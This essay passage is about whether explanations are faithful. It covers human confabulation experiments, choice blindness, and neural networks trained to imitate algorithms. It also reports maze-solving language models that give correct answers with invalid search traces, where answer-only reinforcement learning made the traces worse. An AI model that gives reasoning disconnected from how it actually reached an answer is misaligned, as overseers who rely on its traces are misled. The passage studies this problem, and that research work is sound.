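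Selection can mislead people as well as help them. Miller describes experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people explained a patient's symptoms by one disease or by several. They tended to choose the single disease even when they had figures showing that the combination was more likely. In another study, people received song recommendations with explanations that varied in accuracy and completeness. Accurate but incomplete explanations were the least popular, and people who received them asked for clarification more often. Leaving things out works well when the speaker knows what the listener is wondering about, but a program that prints the same explanation for everyone does not tailor it to each person's question.

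Miller also suggests that a less likely explanation may sometimes be better if it is more convincing and the aim is to get someone to act in a positive way. This gives up the maxim of quality for persuasion. Jacovi and Goldberg described the same danger in their example of a judge who trusts a plausible but false account of a program's prediction.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

A justification shows why a decision is good but, as Miller points out, it need not describe how anyone reached that decision. Suppose a bank manager refuses a loan because the applicant resembles someone who once cheated the bank, and the applicant's income is also too low to cover the repayments. The low income justifies the refusal but doesn't explain it. This distinction between justification and explanation is close to the one between steps faithful to the task and steps faithful to the computation.

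The law often requires officials to give reasons for their decisions. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for example, requires this of the Union's administration. A person who knows the reasons can challenge them, and an official who has to write them down may notice that they are weak.

American law requires a government agency to commit to its reasons when it acts, but courts do not normally check whether those reasons were what moved the official who decided. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted, so government lawyers cannot defend the decision later with a better argument. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court had said that judges should not probe an official's mental processes. The bank manager would satisfy such a rule by writing "income too low"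 on the day of the refusal, whether or not that was the real reason.

### Reasons that people did not have

If a court did ask, people could do better only to the extent that they know their own reasoning. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that they often do not know it at all. In their best-known study, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was of the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers tend to hold off choosing until they have seen everything. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

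In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some of which Nisbett and Wilson had chosen to influence a later task. For instance, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Almost all the students could remember the pairs, but they explained their answers in other ways, such as "My mother uses Tide".

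People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby, some with a description of the baby's messy crib and some without it. The two groups found the passage equally moving. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the emotional impact.

Nisbett and Wilson noticed that people who had only heard about an experiment made much the same mistakes as those who had taken part. They inferred that participants work out a plausible cause for their decisions, as an outsider would, rather than remembering how they decided. Psychologists call the result confabulation. By the definition quoted in *Stranger than Fiction*, people confabulate when they answer a question without knowing the answer and without intending to deceive.

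The evidence has limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. An influence that only doubles how often people give an answer may not be the main cause of any one person's answer, so a student who gave "My mother uses Tide" as the reason may have been partly right.

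*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study mistake what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper who says that one pair felt softer may be correctly reporting a real impression and be ignorant only of its cause. That is a fair defence of the shopper's honesty, but the report is still not faithful in the causal sense, because it omits the position of the stockings.

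### A hint from a swinging cord

The closest human parallel to a common test of language models is an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and participants had to find several different ways to tie them together. When someone had failed for several minutes to find the hardest solution, Maier walked about the room and casually set one of the cords swinging. The person typically found the solution within 45 seconds, which was to tie a weight to one cord, swing it like a pendulum and catch it while holding the other.

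Maier then asked how the idea had come to them. Many said that it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, just under a third mentioned the hint. Before giving the real hint, Maier had shown some people a useless one, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had played any part.

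Researchers now test language models by putting hints into questions and checking whether the chain of thought mentions them. In *Lie to Me* (2026), it did so in about 36% to 79% of cases, depending on the type of hint. These figures cannot be compared with Maier's to decide whether people or models are more honest, because his participants saw a movement in the room and described their thinking afterwards, while the models read the hint as text and wrote as they worked. No study seems to have given people the same questions and hints as the models.

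### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson's method compares groups, so it can rarely prove that a particular person's explanation is false. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a method that can. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it.

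People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time to choose between less similar faces, they noticed no more than 27%. Their explanations for the swapped photographs were as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations for the ones they had chosen. Some people cited features that only the rejected face had. Someone who had chosen a blonde woman over a dark-haired one might say they preferred the dark hair, which cannot have been a reason for the original choice. Others described the face they had originally picked, so at least part of what they said matched their choice.

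The researchers called the effect choice blindness. Hall et al. (2010) also found it in *Magic at the Marketplace*, where they secretly switched jams and teas that people had just chosen. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

More recent work casts doubt on whether people really fail to notice the swaps. In the first experiment in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which then sometimes displayed the wrong one. They reported 56% of the swaps at once. After the researchers explained the trick and asked which pictures had been wrong, participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Ten people had never objected during the experiment, and nine of them said they had assumed that the wrong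 pictures were part of it. Participants' pupils also widened when a wrong picture appeared, whether or not they said anything.

A person could recognise a picture as wrong afterwards without having noticed at the time, so the memory test alone does not show that people noticed the swaps when they happened. The second experiment, which used black-and-white faces, gave less clear results. Its 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, although their pupils still widened. Pupils may react to something the person never consciously notices. Still, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable, which also suggests that some people notice swaps and keep quiet.

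This makes human self-knowledge look better, but it does little to make the explanations more reliable. Eight of the ten people who never objected said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they had not chosen. If they noticed the swap, they knowingly made up an answer because the experimenter seemed to want one. Whether or not they noticed, their explanations would mislead anyone who relied on them.

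### When thinking aloud is reliable

All these studies ask people to explain themselves afterward. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that how researchers ask determines how accurate the answers are. In their model, people can report what is in short-term memory, which holds the information they are paying attention to. People who think aloud while working only have to put that information into words, while people questioned later have to retrieve the answer from long-term memory, or guess if they never paid attention to the relevant information.

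A pupil using Euclid's method on 48 and 18 might say, "Two eighteens are thirty-six, that leaves twelve." Under the model, this report should be reliable because the pupil needs the 12 for the next step. But if asked "Why do you find division easier than your classmates do?", the pupil has no memory of such a comparison to report, because they never made one during the calculation.

Ericsson and Simon argue that many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review are of the second kind, such as why people behaved differently from a group they never saw, or how they would have reacted in different circumstances. They also point to a neglected detail in Maier's results, that everyone who did not mention the hint described the solution as arriving in a single step. On their account, these people recognised the solution so quickly that the hint left no lasting trace in memory.

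Reports made during a task match behaviour well in the reviewed experiments. In one experiment, people stated a sorting rule before placing each card, and they followed it on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, people solved block puzzles while thinking aloud. Some felt that a solution had come out of nowhere, but the recordings always showed the steps that led up to it.

The card experiment shows that words and actions agree, but not that the words describe what caused the actions. The look-up program's printed steps also agree with its answer. The puzzle recordings are better evidence because they contain earlier steps that the person later overlooked. Ericsson and Simon accept that the reports are incomplete, because people stop talking when a task becomes difficult and cannot describe skills that have become automatic.

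Asking for reasons can do harm when a skill is automatic. A Go master who judges a position by feel may invent an argument to satisfy a questioner. If the questioner refutes the argument, the master's opinion will probably not change, since it never depended on the argument. A listener, however, may wrongly dismiss a good judgement. The master would be more honest to call the opinion a feeling formed over thousands of games, and to say how often such feelings have been right.

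A newer method measures how well people know the reasons behind ordinary choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked people to make 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, such as a home's size and kitchen quality. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films.

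About half the participants in the housing studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without these participants, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy described that person's process less accurately than the person did. This suggests that people know something about their own choices that they do not infer from their behaviour. Participants were less good at saying which shortcuts they had used to combine the attributes.

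These results are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's. Participants saw the nine attributes on the screen and knew they were supposed to weigh them, whereas nobody in the shop thought of position as a reason to prefer one pair of stockings. People seem to be fairly good at reporting how much they cared about the factors they considered, and poor at reporting influences they never thought of. But someone who wants to know whether a manager's decision was biased is usually asking about an influence the manager never thought of.

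### Which human norms the formal principles capture

The four formal principles described so far each correspond to part of what people expect of an explanation:

| Principle | Human norm it captures | Human norm it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of representation | Treat the same case in the same way, however someone presents it | Give reasons that the listener can understand |
| Motivated steps | Make each step relevant and put the steps in a sensible order | Report how you really found the result |
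| Teaching success | Adapt what you say to what the listener can learn | Describe your own reasoning truthfully |
| Certificates | Give enough evidence for others to check or challenge the claim | Say no more than the listener needs |

Independence of representation is an unusual requirement because people meet it badly even when they try. A doctor violates it if their advice changes when "90% survive" is reworded as "10% die", as does a shopper whose opinion of a pair of stockings depends on its position in the row.

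Motivated proofs come closest to meeting Grice's maxims of relation and manner, but they can conflict with the maxim of quantity. When readers of Gowers's blog disliked proofs that spelled out where each value came from, they were complaining that the program had told them more than they needed. Mathematicians who ask how anyone thought of a step are using a different foil from those who only ask whether the step is valid.

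The greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 shows how a certificate differs from an everyday answer. If a pupil asks why the answer is 6 and not 9, a teacher can say that 9 does not divide 48. If the pupil asks why it is not 3, the teacher can say that 6 is a larger common divisor. Neither reply proves that 6 is correct. The equation 6 = 3 × 18 − 48 rules out every larger number, including those the pupil never thought of, but many pupils would find it less helpful.

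None of the four principles takes account of what a particular listener is asking. A patient who asks a doctor "Why this drug and not the one I had last year?" wants an answer to that specific question. Michie's test comes closest because it measures what people learn, but everyone in the experiments received the same rules. An interactive proof involves questions and answers, but the verifier chooses its questions at random to catch a false claim.

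The four principles also leave out a true account of how the machine reached its answer. People expect such an account when they ask for someone's real reasons, though the experiments show that they often do not get one.

### Whether to ask more of machines

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that human decisions are often opaque too, and that regulators who overestimate human transparency may hold algorithms to a higher standard than is necessary or helpful. People justify their actions to one another by citing beliefs, goals and reasons. Zerilli and colleagues thought explanations of algorithmic decisions should take a similar form, instead of describing the program's internal workings.

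Experiments support the claim that people overestimate how well they understand human decisions. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) describes studies by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues in which participants read about an expert or an algorithm that had to assess a defendant, read a medical scan or choose whom to hire. Participants said they understood the expert's process better than the algorithm's. When other participants first had to explain how the decision would work, their ratings of their own understanding fell, more so for the expert, and in some cases the difference disappeared.

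Bonezzi and colleagues think people assume experts reason as they themselves would. In a further experiment, participants who thought about how they differed from a radiologist became less confident that they understood the radiologist, while their confidence about the algorithm did not change. The team concludes that demanding more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people may be harmful. Young replies that this conclusion depends on evidence that the algorithms are more accurate than people in fields such as hiring and criminal justice.

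Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard in 2022, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Several practical differences support their conclusion. An applicant rejected because of one manager's odd prejudice can try another company, but a program that hundreds of companies use may reject the same applicant at all of them. A neural network may also fail in ways that people would not think to check for. And an engineer can stop a program, change a stored value and see what happens, so it is reasonable to ask for this test with programs even though nobody can run it on a manager.

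The evidence about human explanations also does not show that the lower standard is right. It could equally be a reason to ask more of people. For instance, an employer could have interviewers write down their reasons as they assess each candidate. Ericsson and Simon's model predicts that these reasons would be more accurate than ones given a week later.

### Justification without transparency

Some philosophers would replace the demand for transparency with a demand for justification. Suppose a program recommends that a cancer patient have palliative care instead of chemotherapy. A second program then generates the argument that chemotherapy would take away the patient's enjoyment of food, and that this patient values meals with family above a longer life. The patient and the doctor can judge this argument on its merits without knowing how the first program reached its recommendation.

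Such an argument can outweigh a better track record. Suppose one program is right 99% of the time but gives no reasons, and another is right 80% of the time and gives them. They recommend different drugs, and the second program's output includes the fact that the patient is allergic to the drug the first recommends. A sensible doctor would follow the second program, because the allergy means the first is probably wrong in this case.

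However, a program that can generate arguments for any recommendation will also generate them for bad ones. People would have to notice weak arguments, and plausible arguments are hard to resist. Defenders of justification accept this risk, but reply that people find it easier to spot errors in someone else's argument than to produce a good argument themselves.

A stronger objection is that some errors appear only across many cases. In 2019 researchers studied a program that helped American hospitals decide which patients should receive extra care. It used predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. A written justification for each decision could have cited real symptoms and sounded reasonable. The researchers could explain the bias and suggest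 a better target because they knew the program predicted spending. Justification may be enough for a patient judging one recommendation, but an auditor of the whole system also needs to know what its recommendations are based on.

### When people want a machine to reason as they do

Surveys suggest that the kind of explanation people want depends on the decision. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose among three imaginary, equally accurate AI systems. One could not accurately describe how it reached its decisions, one described a process that felt foreign to human thinking, and one described reasoning designed to resemble that of a thoughtful, informed person. A statistically significant majority preferred the human-like system in 5 of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, bail, military targeting and allocating medical resources. People were least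 likely to have a preference among the systems for forecasting weather and scheduling meetings.

The wording probably favored the human-like system, since "thoughtful" and "informed" are compliments and "foreign" is not. The survey also measured what people said they wanted before they had used any of the systems. But for self-driving cars and kidney transplants, more than half of the participants also rated a truthful explanation of the system's actual decision process as essential or very desirable.

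Professionals may ask a different question. For *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care and interviewed six AI experts. They distinguish "How did the algorithm decide?", which helps developers check a model, from "Why does this make sense?", which matters more to someone who has to act on a recommendation. For example, a program that suggests a new dose might show that the patient's age contributed +0.12 and kidney function +0.15, but a nurse needs to know why the dose is medically sensible for this patient.

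The study had too few interviews to show how common this preference is, but its proposal illustrates how the two demands can conflict. Meske and colleagues want language models to write explanations that fit a nurse's knowledge, and would sometimes put plausibility in context ahead of full detail about the algorithm. They recognise that such explanations must also be faithful. A nurse can check an explanation against medical knowledge, but that will not show whether the program chose the dose for the stated reasons.

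## Checking models trained to imitate a known algorithm

Researchers who train a neural network to imitate a textbook algorithm can run the algorithm themselves and record its steps. Unlike the nurse with the dosing program, they then have a list of the steps the network should take, so they can check exactly whether its steps are faithful to the task.

### Networks that learn textbook algorithms

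Neural algorithmic reasoning is the study of neural networks trained to imitate known algorithms. One such algorithm is insertion sort, which takes each number in a list in turn and moves it left past every larger number. In the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, it swaps the 3 with the 6 and then with the 4, and stops at the 2. The training data include the state of the list after each step, which researchers call a hint. The network learns to predict the next hint and repeats the same computation for as many steps as the algorithm needs. If it has learned the rule for one step, it should be able to sort lists much longer than those it trained on.

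In practice, the network may ignore the hints. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, tested a standard network on 64 lists of 16 numbers. The real algorithm needed 14 or 15 steps for each list. After 4 steps, the part of the network that produces the final answer could already read a correctly sorted list from the network's internal state for 32 of the lists, but the network predicted the hints poorly throughout. Hints also do not reliably improve the answers. In tests of *FloydNet* (2026), a network design for such tasks, they helped with six of 30 algorithms but not with most of the others, though the versions with hints were also smaller.

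A network can reproduce every hint in training and still fail on other graphs. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) studied breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting point, one link at a time. In 6 of 23 training runs, the network matched every hint on all 6,000 training graphs but went wrong on graphs that were both deep and densely linked. After some exact steps, it marked points as reached before the search could have reached them. Almost all the training graphs were at most five links deep, so training never penalized this error. The number of links at each point triggered the error. The network received this number as an input, although breadth-first search does not need it. When the researchers held that input at a typical value, the failures disappeared.

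### Forcing exact steps

*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) describes a network whose design rules out this kind of drift. After every step, each point and link must be in one of a small, fixed set of states, and each point accepts a message from exactly one neighbour. The network stores numbers such as distances separately and can perform only a few exact operations on them. After training on graphs of at most 16 points, it scored 100% on six problems with graphs of up to 1,600 points. On breadth-first search at that size, the better of two ordinary networks got 98.5% of points right but did not get any graph completely right.

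Because there were so few states, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could test every combination of state and message and confirm that each led to the state the algorithm specifies. They also checked how the network selects which neighbour's message to use. Together, these checks guarantee that the network executes the algorithm correctly on a graph of any size, something test scores could not show.

The guarantee comes with limitations. Nodes in the network cannot average their neighbours' values in a single step, as those in ordinary networks can. The network also needs hints, and without them it never learned breadth-first search perfectly. Training may not find the right rules, but people can check the learned rules afterwards.

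Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a similar network for insertion sort. After training on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 128. But the researchers also supplied the result of each comparison between neighbouring numbers, and an extra training signal that marked when a number had reached its place. Without that signal, the network could not sort even lists of 16.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) describes a newer method that requires less supervision. A small network is trained on what an expert program reads, writes and does on a grid, but not on the program's internal states. Someone must still write the expert program. A network with 4,335 weights learned from 75 recordings to simulate Turing machines, including ones it had not been trained on. The researchers then extracted a finite set of rules from trained networks and proved that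 these rules match the expert program. Their proof for the networks themselves depends on assumptions that the researchers could support only with tests.

### A* search and its two lists

Language models record their steps as text, which has no fixed set of states to test. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) made such text checkable by training language models to print the steps of A* search, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a maze.

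A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. For each cell it records g, the number of moves from the start, and h, an estimate of the moves remaining. In these experiments, h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly takes the open cell with the smallest g + h, moves it to the closed list and adds its free neighbours to the open list. When it closes the goal, it traces the route back to the start. Because h never overestimates the moves remaining, this route is a shortest path.

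This example uses a three-by-three grid, with columns and rows numbered from 0 at the bottom left. The start is (0, 1), the goal is (2, 0), and the middle cell, (1, 1), is a wall. Each line of the trace gives an action, the cell's two coordinates, and the values g and h, each preceded by a "c" for cost.

| Printed lines | Open list afterwards, with g + h | Closed list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| create 0 1 c0 c3 | (0, 1): 3 | Empty |
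| close 0 1 c0 c3 | Empty | (0, 1) |
| create 0 0 c1 c2, create 0 2 c1 c4 | (0, 0): 3; (0, 2): 5 | (0, 1) |
| close 0 0 c1 c2 | (0, 2): 5 | (0, 1), (0, 0) |
| create 1 0 c2 c1 | (0, 2): 5; (1, 0): 3 | (0, 1), (0, 0) |
| close 1 0 c2 c1 | (0, 2): 5 | (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) |
| create 2 0 c3 c0 | (0, 2): 5; (2, 0): 3 | (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) |
| close 2 0 c3 c0 | (0, 2): 5 | (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) |

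The path is down, right, right. A* never explores the cell above the start, because another open cell always has a smaller sum.

### What the checker looks for

The checker reads a model's trace line by line and carries out the same operations on its own two lists. It rejects the trace at the first error, of which there are seven types:

| Error | Example on the small grid |
|---|---|
| Malformed line | "create 0 c1" |
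| Wall | Creating (1, 1) |
| Not a neighbour | Creating (2, 2) just after closing (0, 1) |
| Already closed | Returning to (0, 1) after closing it |
| Not on the open list | Closing (1, 0) before creating it |
| Path mismatch | Finding down, right, right but answering with another path |
| Goal not reached | Stopping before closing (2, 0) |

These errors do not include closing cells in the wrong order, so a trace that closed (0, 2) before (0, 0) would apparently pass, even though it would break the central rule of A*. Valmeekam and colleagues say that they do not check whether traces or paths are optimal. A "valid" trace is therefore a legal search that leads to the printed path, but not necessarily a correct run of A*.

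### Correct paths with invalid traces

The models had about 380 million weights each and were trained from scratch. Each trained on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells, with a correct trace and path for every maze. One model's mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two cells. The other model's mazes had walls placed at random on 30% to 50% of the cells, so they could contain loops. The researchers tested both models on 1,000 new mazes of each of five types.

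The Wilson model solved 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of those solutions came with valid traces. The scattered-wall model solved 56.2% of mazes of its own type, and 81.1% of those solutions came with valid traces. So even on the type of maze each model was trained on, some correct solutions came with invalid traces.

Conversely, in about 8% of the Wilson model's outputs across all five maze types, the search was legal but the model printed a different path from the one it had found. A reader who checked only the search would have wrongly predicted the model's answer.

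To test harder problems, the researchers trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long:

| Length of the correct trace | Mazes solved | Valid traces among solved mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

The last row is based on 500 mazes, which means that the model solved 81 and had valid traces for 42 of them.

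Trace length was also an unreliable sign of difficulty. The Wilson model wrote longer traces on Wilson mazes when A* needed more steps, but there was no such relationship on scattered-wall mazes. On 100 grids where the start and goal were in open space, the model solved only five and often wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces in the training data, so that each maze came with its own correct path but the trace from a different maze. Models trained on these swapped traces never produced a valid trace. The table gives the percentage of mazes each model solved. "Caves" are open chambers carved out by a random walk, a type of maze that neither model had trained on.

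| Training data | Wilson mazes | Caves | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, paths only | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Scattered walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Scattered walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Traces helped, since the model trained only on Wilson paths, without traces, solved just 10% of Wilson mazes. But the traces did not have to be about the right maze. Accuracy fell when the training set mixed correct and swapped traces, then recovered as the set approached fully swapped. The researchers infer that the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning.

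They suggest that the extra tokens work like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person could make sense of them. The network may also work out the path internally while printing irrelevant cells. The experiment measured only what the models printed, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Swapping the training data also can't show that the model trained on correct traces ignores its own trace, because the swap produces a different model, which may have learned a different method. To find out whether the original model uses its trace, researchers would have to alter the trace itself, as they have done with language models' chains of thought.

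### Rewarding only the answer

Many developers of reasoning models use reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers and ignores the steps. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their maze models further in the same way. The scattered-wall model's accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 40.8% to 63.7%, while the share of its correct solutions with valid traces fell from 89.0% to 52.1%. The entire gain came from correct paths with invalid traces, since the number of mazes with both a correct path and a valid trace fell from about 363 to about 332 per 1,000.

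Malformed lines became less common across the five maze types, but the model much more often closed cells it had never put on the open list, so its traces made less sense as searches.

This decline does not always occur. In the Wilson model, the same kind of training raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 79.9% to 89.6%, while trace validity stayed near 98%. Rewarding only the answer neither favors nor penalizes valid traces, so validity can fall in one model and hold steady in another.

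### What readers thought of the traces

A trace that helps a model may not help a reader. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested this with questions about which events in a person's life overlapped, such as who else employed someone while they worked at a certain university. They compared full traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, summaries of those traces, explanations of the traces written afterwards, and short rule-generated traces that named the type of overlap and quoted the relevant fact.

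They fine-tuned four language models on each kind, and the R1 traces gave the highest accuracy in three of them. They also recruited 100 people in four groups of 25. Each group saw one kind of text with five questions and answers, and rated it from 1 to 5. These are some of the median ratings:

| Question | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Rule-made traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it help you understand why the model reached its conclusion? | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
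| Could you follow each step? | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The traces that trained models best were the hardest to understand, and the rule-made traces that readers liked most were among the worst for training. The R1 traces were also much longer, so the study can't separate the effects of length and content. The study asked readers for their opinions, whereas the comprehensibility trials based on Michie's criterion tested what people had learned. Readers could not know why the model reached its conclusion, so their ratings measure how plausible the traces seemed.

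In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), the same researchers also fine-tuned small models on deliberately wrong traces generated by rules. One model answered 63.9% of the overlap questions correctly after training on wrong traces, 52.9% after training on correct traces and 60.3% with no traces. But on a set of real search queries, training on correct traces worked better than training on wrong ones. These results suggest that correct traces do not always help.

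### How far the results extend

The maze models are tiny and were trained on only one task, so their behaviour may not carry over to large language models trained on much of the internet. The researchers' test of a larger model gives some reason to doubt that it does. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a general language model with eight billion weights, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A* steps written as English sentences. After training on correct traces, it solved every Wilson test maze, always with a valid trace. On unfamiliar mazes with long corridors, it solved 99.3%, compared with 76.6% after training on swapped traces and 78.2% after training on paths alone.

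Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with the others. Fine-tuning on swapped traces made the model far more accurate, but so did fine-tuning on paths alone, which beat swapped traces on four of the five maze types. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five. In this model, then, irrelevant traces added almost nothing, and relevant ones helped a great deal on some mazes.

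The validity score is also strict. Each line of a trace has five tokens, so a trace of 4,250 tokens has 850 lines. If a model got 99.9% of its lines right, with errors at random, only about 43% of traces of that length would be flawless. Validity may therefore fall on long problems because there are more chances for error, not because the method is worse. Many errors would be harmless, since a mistake in a dead end need not affect the path. This objection does not apply to the swapped traces, which are unrelated to the mazes they accompany.

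*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study with some of the same researchers, moves from mazes to school mathematics. Its computer-generated word problems come with a complete record of which quantities depend on which. In one problem, the number of organs in a manatee is its 21 salivary glands plus its 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). If a trace replaces the number of salivary glands with the number of manatees in each marsh, which is also 21, it gets the right total from the wrong quantity, and the checker rejects it.

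Small models trained on correct traces of up to 15 operations almost always gave correct answers and valid traces on similar problems. On problems with 23 operations, they answered 58% correctly, and 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of these invalid traces had no mistakes in form or arithmetic, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have missed the errors in them.

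Models trained on swapped traces answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, mainly because many of those problems were short. Accuracy was only 20% on problems with 15 operations and 17% on problems with 23, while always answering "zero" would score about 15%. This suggests that an irrelevant trace is enough only when the network can solve the problem without written steps. The small maze models do not fit this pattern, since swapped traces helped them most on unfamiliar mazes.

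Because the check is all-or-nothing, a trace can score zero whether it is mostly intact or unrelated to the problem. In another experiment, a model trained on traces with 10% of their tokens shuffled solved 60% of the hardest problems, about as many as a model trained on clean traces, yet none of its traces passed the check. With 30% shuffled, accuracy dropped to 28%. Puduppully and colleagues call their conclusions "deliberately narrower" than the claim that chains of thought do not matter, and note that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the network.

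### Whether to call a trace thinking

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that researchers should stop treating the text a model writes before its answer as a record of thought. DeepSeek's researchers had highlighted an "aha moment" in R1's traces, where the model seemed to have a sudden insight. A person who says "aha" reports a change that has happened in their mind. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, a language model has no such internal state to report, and the only difference at the next step is that its text now contains "aha".

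That argument is hasty, because some change in the network's unwritten computation could have made "aha" likely. Testing whether this happens requires experiments on the network's internal states. But they are right that the word alone is not evidence of an insight.

Their practical worry is that traces can lead people to trust wrong answers. They cite a study by members of their group in which people who could not check a model's answer themselves became more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong, after seeing the model's trace or a summary of it. They also point out that an early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and that its accuracy fell when DeepSeek retrained it to write more readable ones. They would let models write whatever traces lead to the best answers, and have users or outside programs verify those answers. They make an exception for a model's instructions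 to other software, because these have real effects and must make sense outside the model.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a trace need not have a meaning people can interpret, though they do not claim that traces are always meaningless. When a trace does have such a meaning, they say it may come from imitating human writing in the training data.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue the opposite, that evaluators should examine traces as well as answers. They define reasoning as a search in which each step, and the decision to stop, depends on earlier results. A network with a fixed number of layers can take only a limited number of such steps before it outputs its next token, but it can continue the search without limit if it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. They accept that reasoning can happen unseen, as it did when Stephen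 Hawking could no longer speak. They favor written steps because an observer can inspect them to find where a solution went wrong. They would therefore score traces for both validity and faithfulness.

The argument about layers shows what written steps make possible, but it doesn't establish how a particular model uses them. The models trained on swapped traces wrote thousands of tokens from which an observer could have learned nothing about how they solved the maze. These models do not contradict the argument, because it concerns problems that grow without limit and every maze in the experiments was 30 by 30.

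The two policies conflict less when an answer is easy to check. Anyone can verify a path through a maze by following it, and can then read the trace for clues without relying on it. A bank that uses a language model to assess loans has no such test, so Kambhampati's advice to verify the answer is hard to follow. The bank's staff may have little to examine except the trace, and this is when a convincing but wrong trace would do the most harm.

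## Whether a language model's stated reasoning produces its answer

The bank's staff could rely more on a trace if they knew the model had used it to reach its answer. Many researchers assume that models use their chains of thought this way. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chain of thought, and used a language model to classify their claims. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety argument would fail if the chains did not describe the model's computation. Another 15.2% presented chains to readers as explanations but did not depend on their being accurate. The first figure was higher for medical papers (14 of 35) and papers on autonomous robots (14 of 37), though these groups are small. Neither percentage fell over the period. Both are estimates, because the classifier read only excerpts.

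### Four conditions

Barez and colleagues require four things of a faithful chain of thought:

- Causal relevance: every written step matters. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the written reasoning, and not from some other factor that the reasoning covers up.
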